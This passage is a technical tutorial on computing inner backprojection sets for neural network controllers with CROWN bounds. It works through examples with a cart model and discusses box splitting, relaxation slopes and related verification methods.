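In the two-dimensional example, the cart's next position is x₁ + x₂ + u/2 and its next velocity is x₂ + u. Over the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] with λ = 0, the control lies between −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. The target has four facets. Take the one that limits the next velocity to 1.5. A larger acceleration raises the velocity, so we insert the upper bound:

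x₂ + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 1.5, or x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 1.

The other facets work in the same way:

| Facet of the target | Worst control | Condition on the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Next position at most 2.5 | Upper bound | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.6 |
| Next position at least −2.5 | Lower bound | 0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ ≥ −2 |
| Next velocity at most 1.5 | Upper bound | x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 1 |
| Next velocity at least −1.5 | Lower bound | x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 1 |

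The two velocity conditions define a wedge that opens to the left from its tip at (1, 0). The box cuts the wedge off at x₁ = −1, leaving a triangle with corners (1, 0), (−1, 2/3) and (−1, −2/3) and an area of 4/3. Both position conditions hold everywhere in the triangle, so they don't shrink it.

At the tip, the bounds allow accelerations from −1.5 to 1.5. The current velocity is 0, so the possible next velocities exactly fill the target's velocity range. The network itself outputs 0 there, so the cart's velocity stays at 0.

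For comparison, we can work out the exact set within the box by hand. The lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 divide the box into four triangles of area 1, and the policy is affine in each:

- On the left, both neurons output 0, the velocity doesn't change, and every state succeeds.
- On the right, the next velocity is 3x₂, so the states with velocities between −0.5 and 0.5 succeed. They cover an area of 0.75.
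- At the top, the next velocity is x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most 1.5 on an area of 0.625. The bottom triangle mirrors this.

The total is 3, so the inner set covers 4/9 of the states in the box from which the network succeeds. One of the missing states is (0, 0.5). The network outputs 0.5 there and takes the cart to (0.75, 1), well inside the target. But the upper bound on the output is 1.25, which would give a velocity of 1.75, outside the target.

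The exact set is also not convex. It contains (−0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) but not their midpoint, (0.25, 0.75), from which the cart would reach a velocity of 1.75. So no single polytope could match the set exactly, however tight the bounds.

The box conditions are easy to forget when programming this, because the four facet conditions look complete without them. Without the box, the wedge extends far to the left, and the state (−5, 2) passes all four conditions. From there, the network outputs 0 and the cart moves to (−3, 2), which is outside the target in both coordinates. The bounds have crossed at (−5, 2), where the upper bound is −0.5 and the lower bound is 2.5. No control lies between them, so passing the four conditions there does not guarantee that the cart reaches the target.

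### The published form for box targets

Everett and colleagues state the result for a target that is itself a box, with corners x′_min and x′_max. In that case, H consists of an identity matrix above a negative identity matrix, and the general formula becomes

(A + B⁺Ψ + B⁻Φ)x ≤ x′_max − c − B⁺ψ − B⁻φ,
−(A + B⁺Φ + B⁻Ψ)x ≤ −x′_min + c + B⁺φ + B⁻ψ,
x ≤ x_max,
−x ≤ −x_min.

The first line keeps the next state below the target's upper limits, and the second keeps it above the lower limits. Φ and Ψ swap places between the two lines. In the paper, a selector function picks the right rows according to the signs in B, much like PyTorch's "where" function. The paper also writes α and β for the offsets ψ and φ, which are unrelated to the α and β in α,β-CROWN's name.

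For the cart, B = (0.5, 1) has no negative entries, so B⁻ is zero and the two matrices are

A + BΨ = [1.25 1.25; 0.5 1.5] and A + BΦ = [0.75 1.25; −0.5 1.5],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The right-hand sides of the first two lines are both (2, 0.5). Dividing the velocity rows by 0.5 gives the conditions x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 1 from before.

With n state coordinates, a box target gives 4n inequalities, which is eight for the cart, 24 for a quadrotor with six state variables and 1,080 for a system with 270. Many may be redundant. For the cart, five of the eight are. Removing redundant inequalities saves time later and does not change the set.

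The version with a general H is useful when the target has slanted facets. This can happen even if the original target is a box, because a polytope computed for one time step can serve as the target for the step before it.

### Why every state in the polytope reaches the target

Take any state x in the polytope. The box conditions put x inside the relaxation box, where CROWN's bounds are valid, so

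Φx + φ ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + ψ.

Now take any facet i. Replacing each control in HᵢBπ(x) with its upper bound where the coefficient is positive, and with its lower bound where the coefficient is negative, can only increase the sum. Therefore

Hᵢ(Ax + Bπ(x) + c) ≤ HᵢAx + (HᵢB)⁺(Ψx + ψ) + (HᵢB)⁻(Φx + φ) + Hᵢc ≤ hᵢ.

The last step is the facet's condition, which x satisfies because it lies in the polytope. The same argument works for every facet, so the next state lies in T and x belongs to the backprojection set. Everett and colleagues prove the result for box targets in essentially this way.

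The proof also extends to whole regions of starting states. For goal-reaching, *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2025) explains that a starting region inside the inner set is also inside the exact set, because the exact set contains the inner set. Its own method is for nonlinear systems.

For a box of starting states, this check needs no solver. We maximise the left side of each inequality over the box, using the formula CROWN uses to turn affine bounds into numbers, and compare the result with the right side. Suppose the cart starts at a position between −0.5 and 0.5 with a velocity between −0.1 and 0.1. Both x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂ are then at most 0.8, and the positions are all above −1, so every state in the box is guaranteed to reach the target. If the velocity may range from −0.2 to 0.2, the maximum rises to 1.1 and the check fails. The network still succeeds from every state in this larger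 box, so a failed check doesn't show that the controller is faulty.

The polytope adds no conservatism beyond that of the bounds. The worst control for each facet lies within the bounds, so if a state fails a facet's condition, some control in its range misses the target. Enlarging the set over a given relaxation box therefore requires tighter bounds.

When there are several controls, bounding each one separately can make the result looser. Suppose a facet depends on u₁ − u₂, and both controls equal the output of the same unstable neuron. The difference is always zero, but separate bounds use the neuron's upper line for one control and its lower line for the other, which leaves a gap. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, avoid this by appending each output constraint to the network as an extra linear layer and running the backward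 pass from there. The neuron's two coefficients then cancel before the algorithm chooses a line. Their paper deals with networks on their own, but the method also works for a feedback loop if the extra layer adds the term in Ax. With a single control, as in both examples here, it gives the same inequalities as before, provided the neurons' lines stay the same.

### Why outer sets need linear programs

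The inner set has a closed form because the worst control can be chosen separately for each facet. If the next state is on the inner side of each facet under that facet's worst control, then it is on the inner side of every facet under all the controls, even when no single control is the worst for every facet.

For an outer set, a single control has to satisfy all the facets at once, and checking them one at a time can't establish that. Suppose the bounds allow any acceleration u from −2 to 2, and the cart is at position 5 with velocity −2. Its next position is 3 + u/2, which is at most 2.5 only if u ≤ −1. Its next velocity is −2 + u, which is at least −1.5 only if u ≥ 0.5. Each check passes on its own, but no acceleration satisfies both facets.

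Rober and colleagues point out that the 2021 formula depends on the "for every control" condition, so it can't produce outer sets. They instead solve LPs over the state and the control together, with constraints that put the next state in the target, the control between the bounds and the state in the relaxation box. Maximising and minimising each state coordinate gives a box around the states that satisfy these constraints for some control. This takes two LPs per coordinate, in addition to the two per coordinate that produced the relaxation box, so the cart needs eight in total.

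In principle, eliminating the control gives the exact outer set for the given bounds as a list of inequalities. The elimination pairs every inequality that limits the control from below with every one that limits it from above. The cart has three of each (two from the target and one from the bounds), so there are nine pairs. One pair gives 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6.5, the condition that the state (5, −2) violates. With several controls, the elimination has to be repeated for each one, and the number of inequalities can grow very quickly. The LPs avoid this growth, but their box may include states that no control between the bounds brings to the target.

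A larger outer set has a closed form. For each facet of the target, *DRIP*, by Everett and colleagues, bounds the left side of its inequality from below and keeps the states where this lower bound satisfies the inequality. This amounts to assuming the most favourable control for each facet separately, instead of the worst one. The resulting polytope contains every state that the network brings to the target. It may also contain states like (5, −2), where different facets need different controls. But its sides can slant, so it can fit the exact set better than a box does.

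The one-dimensional example has only one control and one coordinate, and the facet-by-facet calculation loses no precision there. It gives an outer set of [−1/2, 7/6] with λ = 0 and [−1, 7/6] with λ = 1. The slope that gave the larger inner set therefore gives the looser outer set. A system that has to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle needs both sets, so it may be worth computing separate bounds for each.

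### Which relaxation boxes are allowed

The proof for the inner set uses the relaxation box only to conclude that the bounds are valid at x. Any box therefore gives a sound inner set, even if it misses most of the backprojection set. Zhang and colleagues (the 2023 paper, not the one that introduced CROWN) define a "restricted preimage" as the set of inputs in a chosen region that lead to the desired outputs, and they prove that their polytope lies inside it for any choice of region.

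With the box [0, 1.5] in the one-dimensional example, the neuron is now stable, so both bounds equal −0.5x and the inner set is [0, 1]. This set contains exactly the states in the box that reach the target. It leaves out the successful states from −0.5 up to 0 because they lie outside the box.

Over the same box, the "some control" test does not give an outer set. It also gives [0, 1], because the bounds coincide and leave only one control at each state. But the state −0.3, which is outside the box, leads to the target too.

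The cart example shows the same difference. Every state in the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] passes the "some control" test, so the calculation returns the whole box. But the cart also ends up in the target from (−2, 0), which is outside the box, because the network outputs 0 there and the cart doesn't move. The triangle computed over the same box is still a valid inner set.

This is why Rober and colleagues and *DRIP* both start from the backreachable box, which is certain to contain the backprojection set. *DRIP*'s closed-form result requires that every region over which it bounds the network contain this set.

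For an inner set, the backreachable box is optional. An engineer who already knows that the cart will start near the origin can draw a small box there and later combine its result with those from other boxes. Choosing the box's limits directly also avoids solving LPs for the backreachable set.

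## Why the set comes out small or empty

The cart's triangle came from a small box around the origin. Over the whole backreachable box, [−5, 5] × [−3.5, 3.5], the same calculation returns no states at all. CROWN's bounds there (with λ = 0) are

−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 4.25 ≤ π(x) ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4.25,

so the relaxation gap is x₁ + 8.5, which is at least 3.5 everywhere in the box. The next velocity is x₂ + u, so from any state the possible next velocities cover a range at least 3.5 wide. The target's velocity range is only 3 wide, so no state can pass. Yet the network does succeed from many of these states. At (−2, 0), for instance, it outputs 0 and the cart stays in the target.

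This comparison works for any box target. If we combine the upper and lower conditions for state coordinate k, the terms in Ax and c cancel, which leaves

Σⱼ |Bₖⱼ| gⱼ(x) ≤ x′_max,k − x′_min,k,

where gⱼ(x) is the relaxation gap for control j at the state x. The left side is affine in the state, so its minimum over the box takes one line of arithmetic. If that minimum exceeds the target's width in even one coordinate, the inner set is empty, and the engineer knows which coordinate to look at. Passing the test proves little, because the states with a small gap may be ones from which the network misses the target.

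### A wide box

Widening the box makes more neurons unstable and loosens the bound on each unstable neuron. For an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u], the chord is u|l|/(u − l) above the ReLU at zero. This gap is large when the range is wide and zero is well inside it. The gap is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and 4.25 for [−8.5, 8.5], which is the range of both of the cart's neurons over the large box. For [−0.1, 8.5] it is only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for [−1, 8.5], though the two ranges are nearly equal in width.

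If the box shrinks around a bend, the looseness of a ReLU shrinks in proportion. The looseness of smooth activation functions shrinks faster. For its polynomial activations, *BernBRS* proves that the distance between a neuron's two lines is at most a constant times the square of the input range, so halving the range cuts the distance to about a quarter. But a ReLU can also become stable, and then its looseness disappears. Li and colleagues give this as one reason smaller boxes help so much with piecewise linear networks.

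To check whether the box is too wide, we can simulate the network from different states until we find one that it brings to the target, preferably well inside it. We then recompute the polytope over a small box around that state. If the new polytope contains any states, the original box was too wide.

### A small target

A state belongs to the inner set only if every control between the bounds brings it to the target, so the set shrinks as the relaxation gap widens. When the target is small, the set can be empty.

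In the one-dimensional example, suppose we shrink the target from [−0.5, 0.5] to [−0.05, 0.05]. The exact backprojection set is now [−0.05, 0.1], and the backreachable box is [−1.05, 1.05]. With λ = 1, the bounds over this box are

−0.25x − 0.2625 ≤ π(x) ≤ −0.5x.

The right end of the target requires x − 0.5x ≤ 0.05, or x ≤ 0.1. The left end requires x − 0.25x − 0.2625 ≥ −0.05, or x ≥ 0.283. No state satisfies both conditions. Even x = 0 fails. The network outputs 0 there, so the system stays at the centre of the target, but the lower bound allows a control of −0.2625, which would carry the system well past the left end.

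For a target [−r, r] with r up to 1, the same calculation gives an inner set of [1/3 − r, 2r], compared with an exact set of [−r, 2r]. The inner set is missing a stretch of length 1/3 on the left. Because this length doesn't shrink with the target, the method loses a larger share of the exact set for smaller targets, 22% when r = 0.5 and 56% when r = 0.2. When r is below 1/9, the inner set is empty.

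An empty inner set doesn't show that the controller is bad. The bounds here are too loose to approximate the exact set closely from inside or outside. The "some control" test uses the same bounds, and its outer set, [−0.1, 0.417], is more than three times as long as the exact set.

A better slope doesn't help here, because the left end depends on the chord. The box is the only thing left to change:

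| Relaxation box (λ = 1) | Condition from the left end | Inner set | Share of the exact set |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1.05, 1.05] | x ≥ 0.283 | Empty | 0% |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | x ≥ 0.1 | The single state 0.1 | 0% |
| [−0.2, 0.2] | x ≥ 0 | [0, 0.1] | 67% |
| [−0.1, 0.1] | x ≥ −0.033 | [−0.033, 0.1] | 89% |
| [−0.05, 0.1] | x ≥ −0.05 | [−0.05, 0.1] | 100% |

The last box is the exact set, which an engineer can't know in advance. The engineer has to approximate it by splitting a large box into smaller ones or by using the target to shrink it.

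### Controls that vary together

Some looseness comes from treating quantities as independent when they are not. Suppose a craft has two thrusters on opposite sides, the network sets both to u₁ = u₂ = max(0, z), and z ranges over [−1, 1]. The sideways push is u₁ − u₂, which is always zero. But with λ = 0, the separate bounds put each control anywhere between 0 and 0.5z + 0.5. They allow one thruster to be at its upper bound while the other is off, so the push could be anything up to 0.5z + 0.5 in either direction. If the target allows a push of at most 0.2, only the states with z ≤ −0.6 pass, which is a fifth of the range, even though the network succeeds on the whole range.

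Adding the extra linear layer from the previous section fixes this. The backward pass for facet i then starts from the row HᵢBW, where W is the network's last weight matrix. For the thrusters, the shared neuron's coefficient in that row is 1 − 1 = 0, so every state passes. This method requires one backward pass per facet instead of one per control. Comparing each facet's bounds with and without the extra layer also shows whether correlation was the problem.

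*DRIP*, by Everett and colleagues, uses the target's facets in this way for outer sets and attributes much of its improvement over earlier methods to them. But its main comparison, on the double integrator, doesn't test the benefit described here, because that system has only one control and so no correlation between controls. The improvement there must come mostly from using polytopes with slanted sides instead of boxes.

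### Neurons that vary together

Starting from the facet's row removes a neuron that two controls share, but it doesn't help when two separate neurons compute the same thing. If each thruster had its own neuron, with identical weights, the row would contain a 1 and a −1, and CROWN would use the upper line for one neuron and the lower line for the other. An engineer can merge exact duplicates, but most dependence between neurons is harder to spot.

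The cart shows a milder case. At zero velocity, both of its neurons receive x₁ as input and their outputs cancel, so the network outputs 0. At the triangle's tip, (1, 0), the bounds over the small box nevertheless allow controls from −1.5 to 1.5. Raising the second neuron's lower slope to 1 brings the upper bound there down to 0.5, and no choice of slopes brings it lower. Yet the inequality

π(x) ≤ 1 − x₁ + 2x₂

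holds everywhere in the box, and at the tip it gives exactly 0. CROWN can't find this inequality because it depends on how the two neurons move together.

Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much the best possible relaxation of this kind could help. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for ReLU networks that classify images. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between what existing verifiers could certify and what attacks could break. So once the slopes are reasonable, refining the individual lines further is likely to help little, at least on networks of that type.

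*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) attributes the barrier to relaxing each activation function separately. Multi-neuron relaxations avoid it by enclosing the joint inputs and outputs of several neurons, which could yield the inequality above. However, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) notes that the first such method, k-ReLU, is sometimes no better than a single-neuron relaxation. Multi-neuron relaxations are also slow, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) treats only a small selection of neurons jointly, chosen with heuristics that other verifiers use to decide which neurons to split.

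### Depth and clipping

In a deep network, looseness in one layer causes more in the next, because CROWN computes each neuron's input range from bounds that are already loose. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, the quantity max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) always lies between 0 and 0.5, but CROWN with lower slopes of 0 bounds it between −0.5 and 1. A ReLU in the next layer that receives this quantity is always active, so its linear bounds could be exact. CROWN treats it as unstable because the computed range includes negative values, and gives it a chord that is 1/3 too high when the ReLU's input is 0.

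The clipping layers that enforce the control limits can have a similar effect. Over the cart's large box, the bounds on the control before clipping run from −8.5 to 8.5, so both clipping neurons are unstable. With the zero slopes that Everett and colleagues recommend in their 2021 paper, the bounds on the clipped control become the constants −2 and 2, which are the motor's limits. These bounds are 4 apart at every state, but the target's velocity range is only 3 wide. Bounds that equal the control limits across the whole box are a sign of this problem.

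For other networks, the gap identity in *BernBRS* helps to locate the loss. It has one term per neuron, so sorting the terms shows which neurons contribute most. *BernBRS* uses this ranking to decide what to split. If most of the total comes from the clipping neurons or from one late layer, shrinking the ranges of those neurons helps more than adjusting the others.

It is harder to say how much network size worsens the results in practice. *BernBRS* reports a severe case, with image classifiers of up to 2.3 million parameters. The inputs were small boxes around test images, and about half of each box led to the target. *BernBRS* compared its own method with a CROWN-based one that Rober and colleagues had designed for outer sets, adding the corresponding inner set. The CROWN-based method found no inner states in any of 108 runs, despite a median of 4,095 splits, and in 105 of them its outer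 set was the whole box. With about 400 splits per run, the *BernBRS* method recovered between 2% and 85% of the true set on average, depending on the network, and less on wider and deeper ones.

This is a warning about large networks, but weaker evidence about controllers. An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so cutting the box along one of them at a time barely narrows it, whereas a cart has only two. The classifiers also used polynomial activations instead of ReLUs. Because the CROWN-based method scored zero on every network, its results can't show how its accuracy changes with depth. The 2021 paper by Everett and colleagues varied depth from one to ten hidden layers in its forward analysis, but reported only the running time, which stayed below 0.75 seconds without partitioning.

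### The 2021 experiment

In the same paper, Everett and colleagues ran the original test of the inner-set construction on the double integrator, using a ReLU network with two five-neuron layers. They trained the network for 20 epochs on 2,420 examples from a model-predictive controller, which planned ten steps ahead and applied the first control of each plan, with accelerations limited to [−1, 1], positions to [−5, 5] and velocities to [−1, 1].

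The target was [2.5, 3.0] × [−0.25, 0.25], and the analysis went back one time step. Everett and colleagues ran it at four grid resolutions, from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16, computing a polytope for each cell and taking the union. At 2 × 2, the result had clear gaps, mainly because some cells returned empty sets. Their explanation combines the first two causes above. A large target has a large backreachable set, and CROWN's bounds over that set are loose, which leaves few states from which every control within the bounds reaches the target. Finer grids filled in much of what was missing.

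The target's velocity range is 0.5 wide, so a state can pass the width test only if the bounds on its control are at most 0.5 apart. This is demanding because the accelerations span a range of 2.

The paper is inconsistent about what the grid divided. In the description of the experiment it is the target, but in the published algorithm it is the backreachable box. If we take the training limits on acceleration as the control limits, the backreachable box of the whole target is 2 wide in position and 2.5 in velocity. Dividing the target into 16 × 16 cells reduces these widths only to about 1.06 and 2.03 per cell, because most of the box comes from the control limits, but it shrinks the velocity range that each state has to reach to 0.03. Unless the network is almost affine in that region, this should produce more empty sets. Dividing the box avoids this problem because the target for each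 small box is still the whole target. The improvement with finer grids is therefore easier to explain if the program divided the boxes, perhaps in addition to the target.

To check the sets, Everett and colleagues drew random states from each polytope and simulated the network for one step. Every sampled state landed in the target, as the proof predicts. A swapped sign in the code would probably have shown up in this test. The test can't measure how many states outside the polytopes also reach the target, because it only samples inside them.

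To assess how much the inner set misses, the paper relies on plots showing how well the simulated next states cover the target. Coverage improves with finer grids, but it is an imperfect measure. Several regions of states may lead to the same part of the target, so the next states can fill the target even when whole regions are missing from the inner set. The network may also be unable to reach some parts of the target, which even the exact set would then leave uncovered.

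The experiment doesn't give the ratio of the inner set's volume to the exact set's. It also covers only two state dimensions and a single step, so it doesn't show how the errors grow over longer horizons. The same paper uses the quadrotor and the 270-state system only for forward analysis. For neural networks outside a feedback loop, the later *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures the inner set's volume directly and uses an algorithm that maximises it. Because the trained network in the 2021 experiment has only two inputs, one could estimate the missing ratio by simulating a dense grid of states and finding what fraction of the states that reach the target lie in the polytopes.

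## Splitting the box and tuning the relaxation

A small relaxation box gives tight bounds but covers few states. The usual solution is to cut a large box into cells, compute CROWN's bounds and a polytope for each cell, and take the union of the polytopes. Since any relaxation box gives a valid inner set, every state in the union reaches the target, even if we skip some cells or get an empty polytope for them.

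In the one-dimensional example, one cut at 0 is enough to recover the exact backprojection set. The right cell returns [0, 1], as before. The neuron is inactive throughout the left cell, which returns [−0.5, 0]. The union of the two intervals is the exact set, [−0.5, 1].

The cut at 0 works well because the policy bends there. If we cut at 0.5 instead, the left cell still contains the bend and the union is [−0.36, 1], which is 90% of the exact set. But a cell that contains the bend doesn't always lose states. With three equal cells, the neuron is unstable in the middle one, [−0.5, 0.5], yet the union is again exact. The bounds there are loose, but they still keep every next state in the target.

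### Cutting the cart's box

For the cart, the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] gave a triangle of area 1.33, while the exact set within the box has area 3. We now cut the box at x₁ = 0.

In the left cell, both neuron inputs range from −2 to 1. The chords fall from 0.5z + 1 to (z + 2)/3, and the area rule picks λ = 0. The velocity facets then require

x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 2.5 and x₁ − 4x₂ ≤ 2.5,

which leaves an area of 1.5. In the right cell the inputs range from −1 to 2, the chords are 2(z + 1)/3, and the rule picks λ = 1. The conditions become

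−x₁ + 8x₂ ≤ 2.5 and −x₁ − 8x₂ ≤ 2.5,

with an area of 0.75. The total is 2.25, or 75% of the exact set, compared with 44% before the cut. Both neurons are still unstable in both cells, so the whole gain comes from narrower input ranges and from letting each cell have its own slope.

A horizontal cut at x₂ = 0 gives only 2.0. The common rule of cutting the longest side doesn't distinguish between the two cuts here, because the box is square.

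Zhang and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper on preimages that cutting a box loses no states, because the two new polytopes together contain the old one. But the proof needs each neuron that remains unstable to keep its lower slope, and the area rule can change that slope. For example, the state (0.02, 0.32) is in the original triangle, which had λ = 0. It lies in the right cell, where λ is now 1, and it fails the constraint there because 8x₂ − x₁ is 2.54. The loss is tiny and easy to avoid. Bounds computed over a large box also hold in every cell cut from it, as *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) points out, so we can keep the old polytope in the union. For the same reason, when bounds are slow to compute, it can be worth computing them once over the whole box and reusing them in the cells.

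The 2021 algorithm of Everett and colleagues uses the simplest scheme, a uniform grid over the backreachable box. They report the effect of a grid only for the forward analysis of the double integrator. There, using 16 cells reduced the over-approximation error from 1,590 to 34 and raised the running time from 0.017 to 0.263 seconds, about as long as 16 separate runs would take.

A uniform grid wastes computation, though. Over the cart's large box, 41% of the area lies outside the backreachable set, and cells entirely in that part can contribute nothing. A coarse grid may not help at all. If we cut the large box once at x₁ = 0, the area rule still returns nothing for either half.

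### Cutting the target instead

It may seem just as good to cut the target, since a smaller target has a smaller backreachable box. In the one-dimensional example it makes things worse. Take the halves [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5]:

| Target | Relaxation box | Inner set | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.17, 1] | 1.17 |
| [−0.5, 0] | [−1.5, 1] | [−0.25, 0] | 0.25 |
| [0, 0.5] | [−1, 1.5] | [0.43, 1] | 0.57 |

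The two halves together give 0.82, less than the undivided target (the first row uses λ = 1). Halving the target narrows the relaxation box only from 3 to 2.5, because most of the box's width comes from the control limits. But every control between the bounds now has to bring the state into the same half.

At x = 0.2, for example, the bounds for the right half allow next states from −0.16 to 0.1. This range lies entirely inside the original target but crosses the border between the halves, so the bounds can't guarantee that the state reaches either half. This is another instance of LaValle's point that strong backprojections can't be assembled from those of the individual goal states. Splitting the target more finely makes this problem worse, because the relaxation gap stays about the same while each piece shrinks.

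Cutting the target can still help. The search with only the left half of the target found the states from −0.25 to −0.17, which the search with the whole target missed, and an engineer can add them to the union. But if there is time for only one kind of cut, it is better to cut the box and keep the whole target for every cell.

### Choosing slopes for the size of the set

The lower slope λ of each unstable neuron can take any value between 0 and 1, and *Closing the Loop* (2026), a method for nonlinear feedback loops, notes that every choice gives a sound bound. A program can therefore search for good slopes and stop at any time without losing the guarantee. α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that does this, uses projected gradient descent, which takes a small step to improve the bound and then moves any slope outside the interval back to the nearest end.

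The harder question is what to improve. When a verifier checks a single property, it cares about the worst value of the bound anywhere in the box. For an inner set we care about how many states pass, and these goals can disagree. With a common slope λ for both of the cart's neurons and no cuts, the upper velocity facet requires

(0.5 − λ)x₁ + (1.5 + λ)x₂ ≤ 0.5,

and the lower facet mirrors it. The area of the resulting set is 2/(1.5 + λ), so it falls from 1.33 at λ = 0 to 0.8 at λ = 1. The worst value of the bound on the next velocity is 3 for every λ from 0 to 0.5. An optimiser that looks only at the worst value has no reason to prefer λ = 0 over λ = 0.5, although the latter costs a quarter of the area.

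Changing λ rotates the upper facet about the point (0.25, 0.25). The second neuron's input is zero there, and the line λz passes through zero whatever its slope. Each slope therefore wins on one side of that point and loses on the other. The triangle for λ = 0 is wide on the left, the one for λ = 1 is wide on the right, and both are valid, so we can take their union. It has an area of 1.63, more than any single slope achieves, and the slopes in between would add nothing to it. The price is a second polytope. (The same trick in the right cell of the cut box raises its area from 0.75 to 0.82.)

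With many neurons, nobody can work out the area by hand as a function of the slopes, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw N states x₁, …, x_N at random from a cell of volume V and let gᵢ(x, λ) be the margin by which state x satisfies the condition for facet i under its worst control. The polytope contains x if the smallest margin is at least zero, so its volume is roughly V times the share of samples it contains.

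This count has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in λ usually leaves it unchanged. The algorithm therefore smooths it twice. It replaces the yes-or-no test with the sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1, and it replaces the smallest margin with a smooth function that is close to it:

volume ≈ (V/N) Σⱼ σ( −log Σᵢ exp(−gᵢ(xⱼ, λ)) ).

Gradient descent can now increase this quantity. Each facet has its own slopes, because each has its own backward pass through the network.

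The smoothed figure guides the search but is a poor estimate of the volume. A state exactly on the border of a one-facet set counts as half a state, and one that fails by a small margin counts as almost half. This doesn't affect the guarantee. If the samples are unrepresentative or the optimiser gets stuck, the polytope is smaller, but every state in it still reaches the target.

### Splitting on a neuron

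We can cut the box where a neuron switches on, instead of along a coordinate. If z is the input of an unstable ReLU, the neuron outputs z in the piece where z ≥ 0 and 0 in the piece where z ≤ 0, so its bounding lines are exact in both pieces.

For the cart, splitting on the first neuron cuts the box along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0:

| Pieces | Area of the inner set | Share of the exact set |
|---|---|---|
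| Whole box, λ = 0 | 1.33 | 44% |
| Cut at x₂ = 0 | 2.00 | 67% |
| Cut at x₁ = 0 | 2.25 | 75% |
| Split on one neuron | 2.25 | 75% |
| Cut at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 | 2.67 | 89% |
| Split on both neurons | 3.00 | 100% |

The last two rows both use four pieces. Splitting on both neurons produces the four triangles from the earlier hand calculation, and the policy is affine in each.

The cart's controller has only one hidden layer, so the border between the pieces is a straight line. In a deeper layer, z is itself a nonlinear function of the state, and no single linear inequality describes where it changes sign. Zhang and colleagues' later paper, *PREMAP*, suggests using any plane between the lower and upper bounds on z as the border. Such a plane separates the pieces but can break the guarantee.

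Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, a neuron in the second layer receives z = max(0, x) − 0.2, and the network succeeds if that neuron's output is at most 0.1, which means x ≤ 0.3. With λ = 0, the lower bound on z is −0.2 everywhere. Dividing the box by the sign of this bound puts all of it in the inactive piece, where the calculation sets the neuron's output to 0 and so accepts every state, including x = 1. To be safe, the inactive piece should contain only states where the *upper* bound on z is at most 0 (here x ≤ −0.6), and the active piece only states where the *lower* bound is at least 0. The states in between belong to neither piece and are lost. Splitting on the first layer's neurons until they are all stable avoids this loss, because the inputs to the second layer are then affine in the state.

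A split also gives us information about the other neurons. In the inactive piece z is never positive, so adding βz to a lower bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0. The term can only make the bound smaller within this piece. But when earlier layers are relaxed too, the relaxation admits combinations of neuron values with z > 0, which can't occur in this piece. The term raises the bound at those combinations, so they loosen the final result less. β-CROWN optimises the multipliers β along with the slopes α, hence the name α,β-CROWN. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the term can't enlarge the polytope directly, because we already know z exactly at each state.

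Zhang and colleagues tested the multipliers on a handwritten-digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons. With the largest pixel perturbation they tried, the inner set covered 17% of the true set without the multipliers and 75% with them. On patches of arbitrary pixels, the multipliers helped less, raising coverage from 38% to 43% in one case. They report no comparison for controllers.

Optimised slopes and neuron splitting remain standard in 2026. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents them as the basis of current verifiers and says that scalability depends on the choice of neuron to split. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls branch and bound, which alternates between splitting and bounding, the state of the art for refining a relaxation. GCP-CROWN, another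 member of the family, adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that tie several neurons together. These address the precision lost when neurons vary together, which no choice of slopes can recover.

### Deciding which piece to split next

Since a uniform grid spends as much on hopeless cells as on promising ones, the preimage algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 grows a tree of pieces and always works on the one with the most to gain. Adapted to a feedback loop, it runs as follows:

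1. Compute a polytope for the whole box, with slopes tuned for volume.
2. In each piece, sample states and simulate one step from each. The share that reaches the target, minus the share that lies in the polytope, times the volume of the piece, estimates how much the polytope misses.
3. Take the piece with the largest estimate and split it in two, either at the midpoint of one coordinate or on one neuron.
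4. Compute new polytopes for the two parts, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the estimated coverage reaches a chosen level, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The union is a valid inner set after every round, so an engineer can stop the program at any time. Splitting a piece from which the network never reaches the target gains nothing, so that piece stays whole. In the cart example, the two halves on either side of x₁ = 0 tie for the next split because the inner set misses an area of 0.375 in each, although coverage is 80% in the left half and only 67% in the right.

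The 2023 algorithm tries cutting along each coordinate and keeps the cut whose polytopes have the greatest total volume. For the cart, it would pick x₁. But early on all the trial polytopes may be empty, and then every coordinate scores zero. PREMAP, the successor that Zhang and colleagues published in a journal in 2025, scores the cuts with the sigmoid instead, so a cut scores higher if it brings the facets closer to the cell, even when the polytopes are still empty. Across the controllers they tested, this reduced the number of polytopes by 44% on average and the time by 51%.

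Both versions split on the neuron that divides the samples most evenly. This takes only one pass of the samples through the network, but it doesn't account for how loose the neuron's linear bounds are. A neuron can also split the box in half and have almost no influence on the control.

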